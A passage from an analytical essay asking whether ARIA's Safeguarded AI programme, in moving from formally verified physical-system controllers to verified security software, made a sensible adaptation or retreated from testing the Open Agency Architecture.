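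The security teams don't have to use ARIA's toolkit. In SoTA Letters, Ammann invited them to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". This is the quickest way to produce verified software, but it limits what ARIA can learn about its largest investment. If a team verifies an important program using Claude and an existing proof language, that shows AI has made formal verification easier, but not that the new modelling language was worth building. ARIA could test whether it was by having two teams verify the same component, one with the toolkit and one without.

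### Sensible adaptation or retreat?

The case for adaptation is strongest on funding. ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase before awarding £18 million for abilities that companies were about to develop themselves, and the past year's results have mostly supported that decision. Security teams can attack a verified program within weeks, whereas a grid operator might need years to learn whether a controller prevents rare blackouts. AI is already finding serious flaws in widely used software, so waiting for a more general demonstration would have had real drawbacks.

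The changes are also consistent with Dalrymple's 2024 statement that one successful demonstration out of three would make the programme worthwhile. In November 2025, ARIA said that its conviction in the vision was unchanged.

The argument for calling it a retreat is that ARIA no longer funds a dedicated effort to test whether provably safe learned systems can compete with ordinary ones, which sceptics said they couldn't. Building a verified firewall doesn't show that the sceptics were wrong, because a firewall is conventional software, and the HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can resist skilled attackers. The new projects may produce verified software faster and on a larger scale, which would be valuable, but they start from the area where formal methods were already strongest.

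Faster AI progress also doesn't fully explain why the programme moved away from physical systems. If commercial models can now write world models and search for proofs, a grid demonstration should be cheaper than it looked in 2024. Dalrymple answered that AI will change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needs results sooner, and software provides them. That is a good reason to do the security work first, but a weaker one for dropping a second phase of £8.4 million for the physical systems that were supposed to test the method.

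The goal has changed more than the methods. In 2022, Dalrymple wanted a system that would help end the acute risk period. In 2024, he wanted evidence that would persuade governments and companies to wait for such a system. In 2026, Ammann wants to make society harder to damage, whatever those governments and companies decide. Her aim is more realistic, but even if she fully achieved it, a developer could still build the AI that Dalrymple was worried about.

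The programme therefore appears to have adapted in a way that makes sensible use of public money but tests the Open Agency Architecture less. Verified security software would support Dalrymple's assumption about model checking, mainly for ordinary programs. It would provide very little evidence about whether people can model the world well enough, or specify enough of what must not happen, to contain a far more capable planner.

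ARIA could still reverse part of the retreat. In May 2026, Ammann still had funding for applications to allocate and was considering another call in 2027. A grid team that started in spring 2027 would have about eight months to train a controller, prove a limit on its failures and compare it with the operator's existing one.
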